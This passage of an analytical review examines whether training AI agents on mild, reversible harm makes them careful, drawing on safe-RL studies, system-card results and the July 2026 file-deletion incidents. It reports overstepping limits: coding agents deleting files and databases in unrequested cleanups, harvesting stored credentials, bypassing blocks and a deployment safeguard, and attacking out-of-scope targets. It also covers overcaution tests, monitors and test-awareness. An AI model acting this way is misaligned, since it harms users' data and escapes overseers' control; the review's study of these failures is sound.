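Li and colleagues also tested three methods that build a safety limit into the policy's training, including one that used a Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting penalty weight described earlier. All three started with a policy that had already learned the task from demonstrations, and all three ended with far lower rewards than the new method. On one pushing task, the Lagrangian agent scored 421, while the new method's agent scored 4,594. The researchers suspect that the safety objective pulled the policy away from what it had learned beforehand. The mild-harm proposal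 could run into the same problem, since it would also add a penalty to a model that can already do most of its work.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) returns to Kahn and colleagues' idea that a robot should detect when its risk estimate is unreliable. Its critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or there is little evidence for the estimate. Shithil and Liu tested this on a robot arm that had to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching sensitive parts of a motherboard. They trained each method for three sessions of three hours.

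| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| SAC, no safety layer | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Older critic with recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| New critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| New critic, risk and evidence | 15 | 83% |

The penalty reduced unsafe events by about a quarter and improved the final success rate, which mildly supports the proposal. Unsafe events fell sharply only when the arm also stopped for actions whose risk it could not judge. In a simulated task of carrying a nut to a peg, the gain was smaller, with 310 unsafe events compared with 358 for the older critic.

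### Undoing every mistake

Rollback-augmented Q-learning, developed by Sorstkins and colleagues, combines an estimate of reversibility with the ability to undo a move. When a move turns out at least three times as bad as the agent expected, the agent updates its estimate of that move and returns to the state before it. This is close to the last two steps of the proposal, in which the trainer updates the policy and restores the environment.

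The tests used two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls. Falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004, and total reward improved by 55%. In the second, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger and loses 10 points for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. Illegal moves dropped from 110 per episode to 0.07, and reward improved by 66%.

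The researchers then removed parts of the method. Rollback alone gave slightly better rewards than the full method in both worlds. The added penalties without rollback left failures about as frequent as before, or slightly more frequent. This isn't strong evidence against penalties, because the ordinary agent already lost 100 points for each fall.

The result also isn't evidence of learned caution. The agents without rollback had trained without it from the start. The researchers never removed rollback from an agent that had trained with it, so nobody knows whether such an agent would have stayed away from the cliff.

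The taxi results suggest that the agent using the full method learned little caution. It triggered 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost the same as the ordinary agent's 110.2 illegal moves, so it apparently kept trying such moves and having them undone. Undoing these moves also explains the gain in reward. Avoiding 110 penalties of 10 points adds about 1,100 points, and the reward rose by 1,086. At the cliff, 2.2 fewer falls add about 220 points, and the reward rose by 220. Neither agent was good at its task. Beside the cliff, both needed about 180 moves on average, while the shortest safe route takes 13.

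So the result shows the value of an undo button in an environment that has one, much as YoloFS did for files.

### Harm in training, in the finished task and in a new environment

Robots are expensive, so most of these studies count the harm done while the robot is still learning. Reducing that harm matters less for the mild-harm proposal, because its training accidents do little damage and the agent is supposed to learn from them. A critic that halves the damage in training may meet a robotics laboratory's needs, but that reduction may not show whether the trained policy is careful.

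Reducing harm during training may not reduce it afterward. Kahn and colleagues' car had fewer high-speed crashes in training when it took uncertainty into account, but after training both versions did about equally well, completing almost 70% of their runs without a collision. Shithil and Liu tested each policy in 50 attempts after training, but they reported only how often the connector went in. A success rate of 83% can't be used to tell whether the other attempts damaged the motherboard or merely missed the slot.

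A new environment is harder still, because the critic can fail along with the policy. Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, then measured how well each critic distinguished safe runs from unsafe ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The older critic's score fell from 70% to 58%, and theirs fell from 84% to 74%. In the changed setting, their critic missed 43% of the unsafe runs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the same weakness in filters that predict future outcomes. These filters can rate an unfamiliar hazard as safe with high confidence.

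The drone in unfamiliar hallways and the extra-wide car are the best evidence here that lessons from minor accidents carry over to new surroundings. But both still had to avoid the same kind of accident as in training, a collision with a wall or the edge of a road, and it was no more serious.

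## Language-model agents trained to protect files and users' work

OpenAI has trained its coding agents since at least November 2025 to avoid one kind of mild damage, overwriting a user's edits. It reports how often its models avoid this in system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their training and safety tests. Customers also run these agents on their own computers, so people can compare the scores with the agents' behavior in real use, which is rarely possible for the robot experiments.

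### A simulated user who edits the same files

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models, built for its coding agent of the same name, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. A file that has changed since the agent last read it can look like a mistake, and a single git command can discard the changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run such a command.

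The remedy was reinforcement learning in which a second model plays the user and makes edits during the episode that conflict with the agent's work. The agent receives a reward if it does not revert them. For example, if the simulated user changes a value in a settings file that the agent is reorganizing, the agent gets the reward if it builds on the changed file or asks about the change, but not if it restores its own copy.

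OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions, scored from 0 to 1 (higher is better). GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had the new training, scored 0.75. A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the same training, scored 0.76, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.88. OpenAI had trained it with the simulated user as well, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model would settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

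The largest gain therefore came with a new written rule. The score had also risen by 0.04 from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI does not say that either model received the simulated-user training. That rise is almost as large as the 0.05 gain for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each new model also differed from the previous one in many other ways, so the training could have had a useful effect or a very small one.

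### Undoing its own work and sparing the user's

Leaving a user's edits alone is harder when the agent's task is to undo changes. If a user asks the agent to undo everything it did that afternoon, and she has been working in the same files, the agent has to separate her changes from its own. Restoring the files to their state at noon would lose her work. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this problem with a case in which restoring a file lost a second person's paragraph.

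OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training in which agents had to revert their own changes after long episodes while protecting simulated user work that nobody had pointed out to them. The card compares four models on the older test and on a set of long, difficult cleanup jobs. In the table, "perfect reversion" is the score for undoing the agent's own changes exactly.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
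|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the older test, and better than its predecessor, but it preserved the user's work in the cleanup jobs even less often than its predecessor had. Both tests concern the loss of somebody's edits, but the agent is doing a different job in each. GPT-5.3-Codex had learned to leave edits alone while building something, yet it still destroyed most of them while cleaning up.

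This is some evidence against a proposal that needs caution learned on small files to carry over to large databases, but it is limited. OpenAI chose the cleanup jobs because they were difficult, and in a long session an agent can lose track of who changed what, which is a failure of memory more than of caution.

Between the last two rows, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, perfect reversion rose by 0.34, but the score for preserving users' work rose by only 0.04. If the new training began with GPT-5.5, it mostly made the agent better at undoing things. The big improvement in preserving users' work came one model earlier, and the card doesn't explain it.

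Skill at undoing is valuable in itself, because a coding agent that can undo its own changes without affecting anything else can reverse more of its mistakes. But here, as with Eysenbach and colleagues' robots, the agent, not the trainer, repairs the damage.

OpenAI also tested how GPT-5.5 behaved in ordinary work. It cut off recordings of its employees' coding sessions partway through and had the new model continue them. Another model imitated the responses of outside tools, so the agent could not cause real damage. A monitor rated each continuation for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4. The imitation was convincing, since a judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair was right only 52.5% of the time, close to chance.

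In these simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, nearly always in minor ways. The monitor rated 0.01% of cases a 3 for both models. But the behaviors that became more common included treating existing work as the agent's own, ignoring limits on which code to change, and acting when the user had only asked a question. So in the sessions that most resembled real use, OpenAI found more of the confusion about whose work it was that its training was supposed to reduce, even as the model's score on the dedicated test reached its highest value.

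### GPT-5.6 without the extra instructions

Until then, OpenAI had tested and released its models with extra instructions against overwriting. On 9 July 2026 it released GPT-5.6 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable) without those instructions. It relied on training instead, so that the agents could work more independently without becoming careless.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the testers put user changes and data where the agent is likely to overwrite them. One score measures how often the agent leaves them intact, and the other measures how often it does so and also solves the task correctly. Dividing the second score by the first gives the share of runs that solved the task among those that left the user's work intact.

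| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and solved the task | Share of careful runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. Some of this gap may be noise, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.90 in its own card. OpenAI does not specify whether GPT-5.5 kept its old instructions for the comparison. If it did, Sol's training had replaced most of the protection that a written rule used to provide.

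GPT-5.5 failed the task in half of the runs in which it overwrote nothing, and an agent that makes little progress has fewer chances to overwrite anything. For this test, the cards before GPT-5.6 gave only how often the agent avoided overwriting work, so some of the reported rise from 0.66 to 0.90 may come from runs in which the agent did no harm because it was stuck. Sol overwrote work in more runs than GPT-5.5 but completed the task in a slightly larger share of its other runs, so their combined scores were level.

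OpenAI now tests for overcaution too. One of the card's new tests checks whether an agent asks for permission even when the request is clear and no policy requires confirmation. OpenAI treats such unnecessary questions as a way of avoiding the task.

### A forecast of more severe actions

In the same card, OpenAI warned that it expected Sol to take more actions at severity level 3 than GPT-5.5, after comparing the two in a repeat of its simulation of employees' coding sessions. The company defines this level as misbehavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When employees began using Sol, monitoring of their real sessions found an increase of about the same size. OpenAI stressed that such actions remained rare in absolute terms and advised users to supervise the model, particularly on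 long tasks.

OpenAI attributes the behavior to the model's eagerness to finish tasks and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence contributed, and it saw stronger effects when the standing instructions told the model to keep going.

In one of its examples, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them under the names given, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working copies of project files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. In another, a job could not read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The PocketOS deletion began in much the same way, when the agent had a login problem and found a key elsewhere.

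Training with a simulated user who edits the agent's files does not obviously prepare an agent for either situation. In both, the agent removed an obstacle by expanding its own authority. The virtual machines held other people's work, but Sol had not seen anyone edit that work.

Planned deletions and reversions were more explicit in Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, which made them easier for a monitor to catch. That helps only if a monitor is running and can stop the command.

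### The July deletions

On 10 July, the day after the release, Sol deleted most of the files in the home directory of the investor and startup founder Matt Shumer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that he was using Codex in a highly autonomous mode called Ultra, in which an agent can hand parts of the work to sub-agents. During a cleanup, one of the sub-agents misread the variable $HOME and ran a command to delete the whole directory. Shumer stopped it partway through.

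Within days, a developer named Bruno Lemos lost an entire production database. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that he had asked Sol for a small set of test data to try an application on his own machine. Sol did this correctly, but after running the tests it started a series of data cleanups he hadn't asked for. It could not restore the database, but Lemos happened to have made a backup by hand an hour earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports a similar account from a third developer, Joey Kudish. Sol finished his task, then began an unrequested cleanup and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which deleted files from his home directory. He recovered from backups.

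Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the cause in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on 16 July (Willison, 2026). The $HOME variable stores the location of the user's home directory. Sol would try to point it to a temporary folder and then mistakenly delete the real home directory.

Such a mistake could happen because a new value for $HOME usually lasts only for the session where the agent sets it. If the agent then runs the cleanup command in another session, $HOME again refers to the user's own files, even though the command looks the same as it would in the first session.

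Sottiaux added that this most often happened when users had given Codex full access without turning on its sandbox or "auto review". The sandbox normally restricts file edits to the current project. Auto review has a second model check risky commands and reject dangerous ones. He also said that such incidents were extremely rare and that the system should not behave like this even with the safeguards off, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

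His explanation fits Shumer's case well but Lemos's poorly, because deleting a production database doesn't normally require a mistake about $HOME. Lemos and Kudish both described cleanup that nobody had requested, which looks more like the eagerness described in the system card than a mistake in a command. There may have been two problems, starting a deletion without being asked and deleting from the wrong place, and each makes the other worse.

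OpenAI's training of models to undo their own changes might even have contributed to the first, by making them more likely to clean up at the end of a job. This is speculation, since no published test compares how often models clean up unasked with and without that training.

An earlier Codex model may have caused the same kind of damage as Sol. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user wrote that a GPT-5.4 model, told to delete unnecessary files in one project, began deleting the whole drive instead and erased 700 gigabytes. Nobody has verified the report. If it is accurate, the model caused this loss despite scoring about 0.86 for avoiding destructive actions.

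### The repairs

OpenAI's first response was mostly about permissions and prompts. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists an update to the developer message (which contains the agent's standing instructions), more guidance toward safer access settings, and further safeguards in the software around the model. OpenAI also promised a detailed post-mortem.

In its August fix, OpenAI reportedly went further by telling Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, strengthening the automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and adding reinforcement learning against destructive behavior. The source, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, is an unsigned summary and therefore weak evidence.

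If the last part is right, OpenAI used a real accident that had harmed customers as the basis for training. The summary gives no details of that training, such as how the reward worked or whether the model deleted anything during it. Because all three changes came at the same time, a later drop in deletions would not show which one had worked. The instruction about $HOME is a narrow rule that prevents one specific mistake but no others.

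The sandbox alone would have protected the home directories because it blocks edits outside the project, but users turn it off for jobs that need wider access.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a written list of actions that require the user's approval. To test this, OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with e-mail, web browsers, and project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, but every task had a safe solution.

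| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Astra took no destructive actions even without the policy, so its caution was in the weights. But the policy also brought Sol's destructive actions down to zero without any new training, so on this test a written rule worked as well as whatever OpenAI had changed between the two models.

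Under such a rule, an agent that believes it is emptying its own temporary folder has no reason to ask anyone, and the workplace test may not expose this weakness. Shortly before Sol began deleting home directories, it had scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on OpenAI's separate tests of asking for confirmation when operating a computer.

The card's alignment tests do not include the older overwriting test, so Astra can't be compared with its predecessors, which scored 0.83 and 0.88. The closest available comparison across models is the simulation of employees' coding sessions. In 54,218 matched tasks, the monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 or above 34 times and Sol 73 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks for Astra and once in 740 for Sol. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two models had equal rates. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Astra's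 reasoning more often showed signs that it suspected a test, but the reduction in severe flags was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs.

However, flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one of the card's examples, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications arrived twice, and Astra took a secret key from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production, because the user wanted an urgent change deployed. None of the four severe cases OpenAI describes is a deletion, but a model that takes keys without permission can reach systems where a deletion does far more harm, as it did at PocketOS.

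Two of the new tests show how Astra reacts when it is blocked. In one, auto review has just rejected a command. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In the other, the obstacle is part of the environment, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have trained on them.

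The part of Astra's training most like the mild-harm proposal is the penalty OpenAI gives for cheating and unauthorized actions whenever they come up in other training tasks. OpenAI then tested Sol and Astra on extremely hard hacking exercises that included a tempting shortcut, a second prize hidden in equipment outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, even though OpenAI had not trained Astra on such traps. This is decent evidence that penalizing misconduct in one kind of task can improve behavior in another, but OpenAI also changed much else between the two models, including the data for their initial training.

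The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result with a different set of simulated hacking exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked other people's software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. So Astra still depended on someone spelling out the boundary in at least one setting where the possible damage was serious. (All of the targets were simulated.)

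Users have also reported damage from the GPT-6 generation in real use. One report is *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint that lasertiger filed on the Codex project's page about GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. Lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000. Systemd starts and manages most other programs on a Linux machine, so losing it can leave a server unable to run. Like the earlier forum post, this is one person's account.

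### How close this comes to the proposal

The simulated-user training includes most of the mild-harm proposal, since the agent can do mild damage and its score depends on whether it does. Damage to the simulated user's files harms no one.

OpenAI describes a reward for sparing the user's edits, while the proposal has a penalty for destroying them, but the two are more alike than they seem. Suppose ten attempts all finish the job and earn 1 point each, but six leave the user's edits alone and four revert them. With a bonus of 2 for preserving the edits, the careful attempts score 3 and the careless ones 1. The average is 2.2, so the careful attempts are 0.8 above it and the careless ones 1.2 below. A penalty of 2 for reverting the edits would produce the same distances from the average.

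These differences are the same as in the staging repair, where the trainer subtracted 2 for a deletion and gave no bonus, so any method that compares attempts within a group makes the same update in both cases. OpenAI has not published which method it used or how large the reward was, but the word "reward" doesn't make this training different from the proposal.

A more important difference is that OpenAI describes no consequence of losing the edit. Its description doesn't mention the simulated user missing the edit, complaining about it or needing it for the next step, as Ravi needed the interview recordings. The score depends only on whether the agent reverted the change.

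The harm is also very specific. The simulated user edits files the agent is working on during the task, and the main test measures much the same situation, so a rising score is evidence that the training works for overwritten edits. The cleanup jobs differed modestly from that situation, and GPT-5.3-Codex did badly on them. The home-directory deletions differed more, because the agents were wrong about what a name referred to and weren't overruling a user's edit.

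The July deletions do not show that the training failed, because nobody knows how many more files a model without it would have deleted. OpenAI has not published an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and leaves the rest unchanged. Here, an ablation would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the simulated user and one without, each tested with and without the cautionary instructions. Testing them on unrequested cleanup and mistaken paths, as well as overwritten edits, would show how broadly the training generalizes.

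The $HOME mistake would be easy to add to training. A trainer could fill the sandbox's home directory with documents the simulated user needs, give the agent jobs that call for a temporary folder, and compare the directory before and after. If the home directory is empty, as it may well be in a container used only to run code, an agent can delete it in every episode without losing points.

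## Where the lesson is kept and whether it lasts

When the trainer restores the user's disk, the interview recordings come back and the agent's context returns to where it started. Any lesson from the accident therefore has to be stored where the rollback won't erase it. The mild-harm proposal stores it in the model's weights. Some researchers instead keep it outside the model, either as a list of forbidden actions that a program enforces or as written notes that the model reads before its next attempt.

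### How an agent forgets a danger it avoids

Further training can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lessons about danger are especially vulnerable because an agent that avoids a danger stops producing examples of it.

In the staging repair, a careful attempt scored 1 and a deletion −1. Let p be the probability of a deletion. If the policy simply chooses between the two, training pushes against deletion with an average strength of

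p · (average score + 1).

When the chance of a deletion, p, is 0.4, the average score is 0.2 and the training push against deleting is 0.48. Once p has fallen to 1 in 1,000, the push is 0.002, or 240 times weaker, and 99% of groups of ten attempts contain no deletion. Other tasks that train the same weights still push on them as strongly as before.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first version 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues built a toy problem to show the effect. An agent walks left or right on a hill that slopes up to the right. It earns more the higher it stands, but it falls off if it goes past either end. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained on a buffer of recorded steps to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s. It quickly learned to turn back before the edge. As training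 went on, falls made up less and less of its data, and the agent ended up always walking right. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty is recorded with the falls and leaves the buffer when they do.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It trains on two lasting collections of states, one from just before each catastrophe and one from safer moments. Half of every training batch comes from each collection, so dangerous states never become rare. The Q-network normally learns to predict the reward r plus the best value available in the next state s′. With intrinsic fear, it learns to predict

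r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′).

On the hill, λ was 40 and the reward for a step was at most 1, so even a 10% chance of falling subtracted 4 points. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents that replayed the recorded falls more often but had no fear model did no better than agents trained with the ordinary method.

The warning also has to come early enough. When the agents had to balance a pole on a cart, some runs went badly because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the pole was already bound to fall. In the video game Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the agent's score, but the agent still died about as often as before.

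*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that learning itself causes the relapses. The researchers made the bottom of the screen in Pong a catastrophe zone and penalized the agent for entering it by more than it could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes never reached zero. To find out why, the researchers took an agent that had mastered the game and counted how often it still tried to enter the zone, both with learning switched on and with it switched off.

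| How the agent chose its moves | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

While it was learning, an agent that always made its most probable move tried to enter the zone about once every 13 episodes, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It never tried to enter after its weights stopped changing.

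Both experiments are old and used small networks trained from scratch, so the rates they measured are weak evidence about language models. The mechanism still applies whenever a developer follows caution training with lengthy training on something else. One precaution is to keep including the damage episodes during that later training. Mild, reversible harm has an advantage over real catastrophes here, because a relapse in the sandbox can be undone with a rollback and gives the trainer a new example to penalize.

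### Whether language models stay cautious through further training

Most of the recent evidence is about refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to count than careless accidents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless records of agents browsing the web or writing code, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows four cases before and after this training.

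| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Some of the rise in completed harmful tasks comes from greater skill. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks after training but still completed four times as many as before, because it had become better at using websites. Refusals are therefore a better measure of forgetting, and they fell on code tasks in all five models.

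The lesson may still have been in the weights, though. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained Llama model to begin its responses with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task but still completed 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 22% without the forced opening. So the model could still distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones to some extent, and the training had mostly changed how its responses began. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier research, and this result fits the one that says safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. Another, called "elasticity", is that the original training data so outweigh the safety data that further training pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior.

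A small amount of further training can cause this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on only 100 harmless examples, which in one version were chosen because they conflicted least with the safety training. Even then, attacks with harmful requests succeeded more than 52% of the time.

All these results come from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning seems to weaken safety less. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), training with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code runs correctly, improved mathematics and coding and left harmfulness essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reliably increased it. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving far from the original model. The theory behind the result also requires the reward to be mostly unrelated to unsafe behavior. That is plausible for mathematics problems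 but less so for an agent rewarded for freeing disk space, since careless deletion is often the quickest way to earn the reward.

Testing the mild-harm proposal requires teaching a model to avoid careless deletions, training it further on ordinary programming, and then counting its deletions again. None of these studies did this. Anthropic's test of its constitution documents comes closer, but the later training in that test was also meant to make the model harmless.

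### A list of forbidden actions

A lesson stored outside the policy can't be overwritten when the policy changes. Saunders and colleagues stored one in a separate network, the Blocker, for agents playing Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the agent for about four and a half hours and stopped every catastrophic move. The Blocker learned to imitate their decisions and then took over from them permanently. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to an agent they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

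In Road Runner, where the player must keep away from a coyote, the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker retained its training, but the agent kept learning, and after 16 million frames it found a way to do this that the Blocker did not recognize. It waited for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths to a twentieth.

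Such a store is also easiest to fill while the agent is still careless. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophic moves, and a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation. At first, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples took about four hours. Once the agent had learned caution, the rate was about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting as many examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

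Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, used a simpler store, a table of every state-action pair that had led to a catastrophe. Before the agent acts, a program sets the probability of any action listed for the current state to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the policy gives 50% to asking Ravi about the recordings, 20% to archiving them and 30% to deleting them. After one accident, the table includes deleting them, and the probabilities become 71%, 29% and 0%.

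The test used a grid where some squares might hold lava that the agent couldn't see. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. The agent with the table was the only one that reliably learned the best route, and it never made the same mistake twice. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. An ordinary agent with the same rewards mostly ended up standing still, probably because repeated penalties taught it to avoid moving. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

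Sharing the table would appeal to companies that run thousands of copies of an agent. But the table works only when the same state comes up again, and a user's disk is never exactly the same twice. An entry for the deletion of PocketOS's volume would not match another company's volume with a different name, and an entry that covers all volumes would also block deletions that customers ask for. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a neural network that generalizes to similar cases, although the network could then block safe actions or allow catastrophic ones. They also assumed that something tells the agent which action caused the catastrophe, but identifying that action is often the hard part.

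The policy itself may also remain as reckless as before. In the example with Ravi, it would still give deletion a 30% probability if someone removed the table.

### Notes that the model writes for itself

Written notes can generalize better than a table, because a language model can apply a sentence to a case its writer never saw. People can also read and correct the notes. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a model could write its own safety rules from very little feedback. His method, EPO-Safe, leaves the weights unchanged. The model attempts a task several times, and after each attempt it is told its score and which steps were dangerous, but not why. After these attempts, it writes up to ten rules, which replace the previous ones in its prompt. Only these rules carry over to the next round.

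In one task, the model had to migrate a database, either by altering its structure step by step or by replacing it in a single action that earned 2 extra points for speed. Replacing it destroyed data, which lowered a hidden score by 10 points. Without warnings of danger, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always chose the replacement. With them, both had switched to the safe step-by-step method by the last of three rounds of five attempts.

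The rules could be specific. In a box world like the one described earlier, the model wrote that entering the box's square was dangerous from the north but safe from the west. When half of all safe steps also triggered false alarms, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but the drop ranged from nothing in two of the gridworlds to 59% in another. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse.

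Gallego also reports that reflection on reward alone makes agents less safe. The strongest case is a race around a small track, where Claude first went the right way round and got a hidden score of 20. After two rounds of writing rules from its reward, it went the wrong way and its hidden score fell to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the rules were simply bad. The pattern is weaker in other tasks. In several, reflection on reward alone led to safer behavior than no reflection, and in two of the office-style tasks it did as well as the full method.

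The comparison is also flawed because the agents without danger feedback were told "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including the dangerous ones. The experiment therefore better models a grader that misses damage than one that gives no information about it. This is still useful to a trainer who relies on a program to compare disks, since a false all-clear can end up in the agent's rules.

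Notes about how to do a job well carry a similar risk. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reusable instructions written from harmless feedback made agents more useful but also more likely to take unsafe actions. Of 50 runs that became unsafe when the agents had these instructions, 24 broke a safety rule without ever achieving the harmful goal.

### Restoring the files and keeping the notes

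Two systems from 2026 combine written notes with rollback while an agent is working. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, Rollback-Induced Reflection. The same language model, acting as a reviewer, periodically checks the agent's progress and decides whether to go back. If so, it picks the latest snapshot from before the trouble began. The system then restores the environment and the agent's context to that point, but keeps a memory of the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed.

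The memory leaves out anything about the present state, because the rollback has just changed it. It can include the fact that the report depends on the interview recordings, which is still true after a rollback. If it also included a note that the disk has 11 gigabytes free, which is no longer true, an agent relying on that note would stop cleaning up.

On a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks without any recovery method. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, notes alone to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%. The system rolled back less than once per task on average.

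Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains in *AgentRewind*, where the agent itself decides when to go back and writes a summary of what went wrong. They tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks using GPT-5.4, then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the agent's context | 65.9% |
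| Without the notes | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

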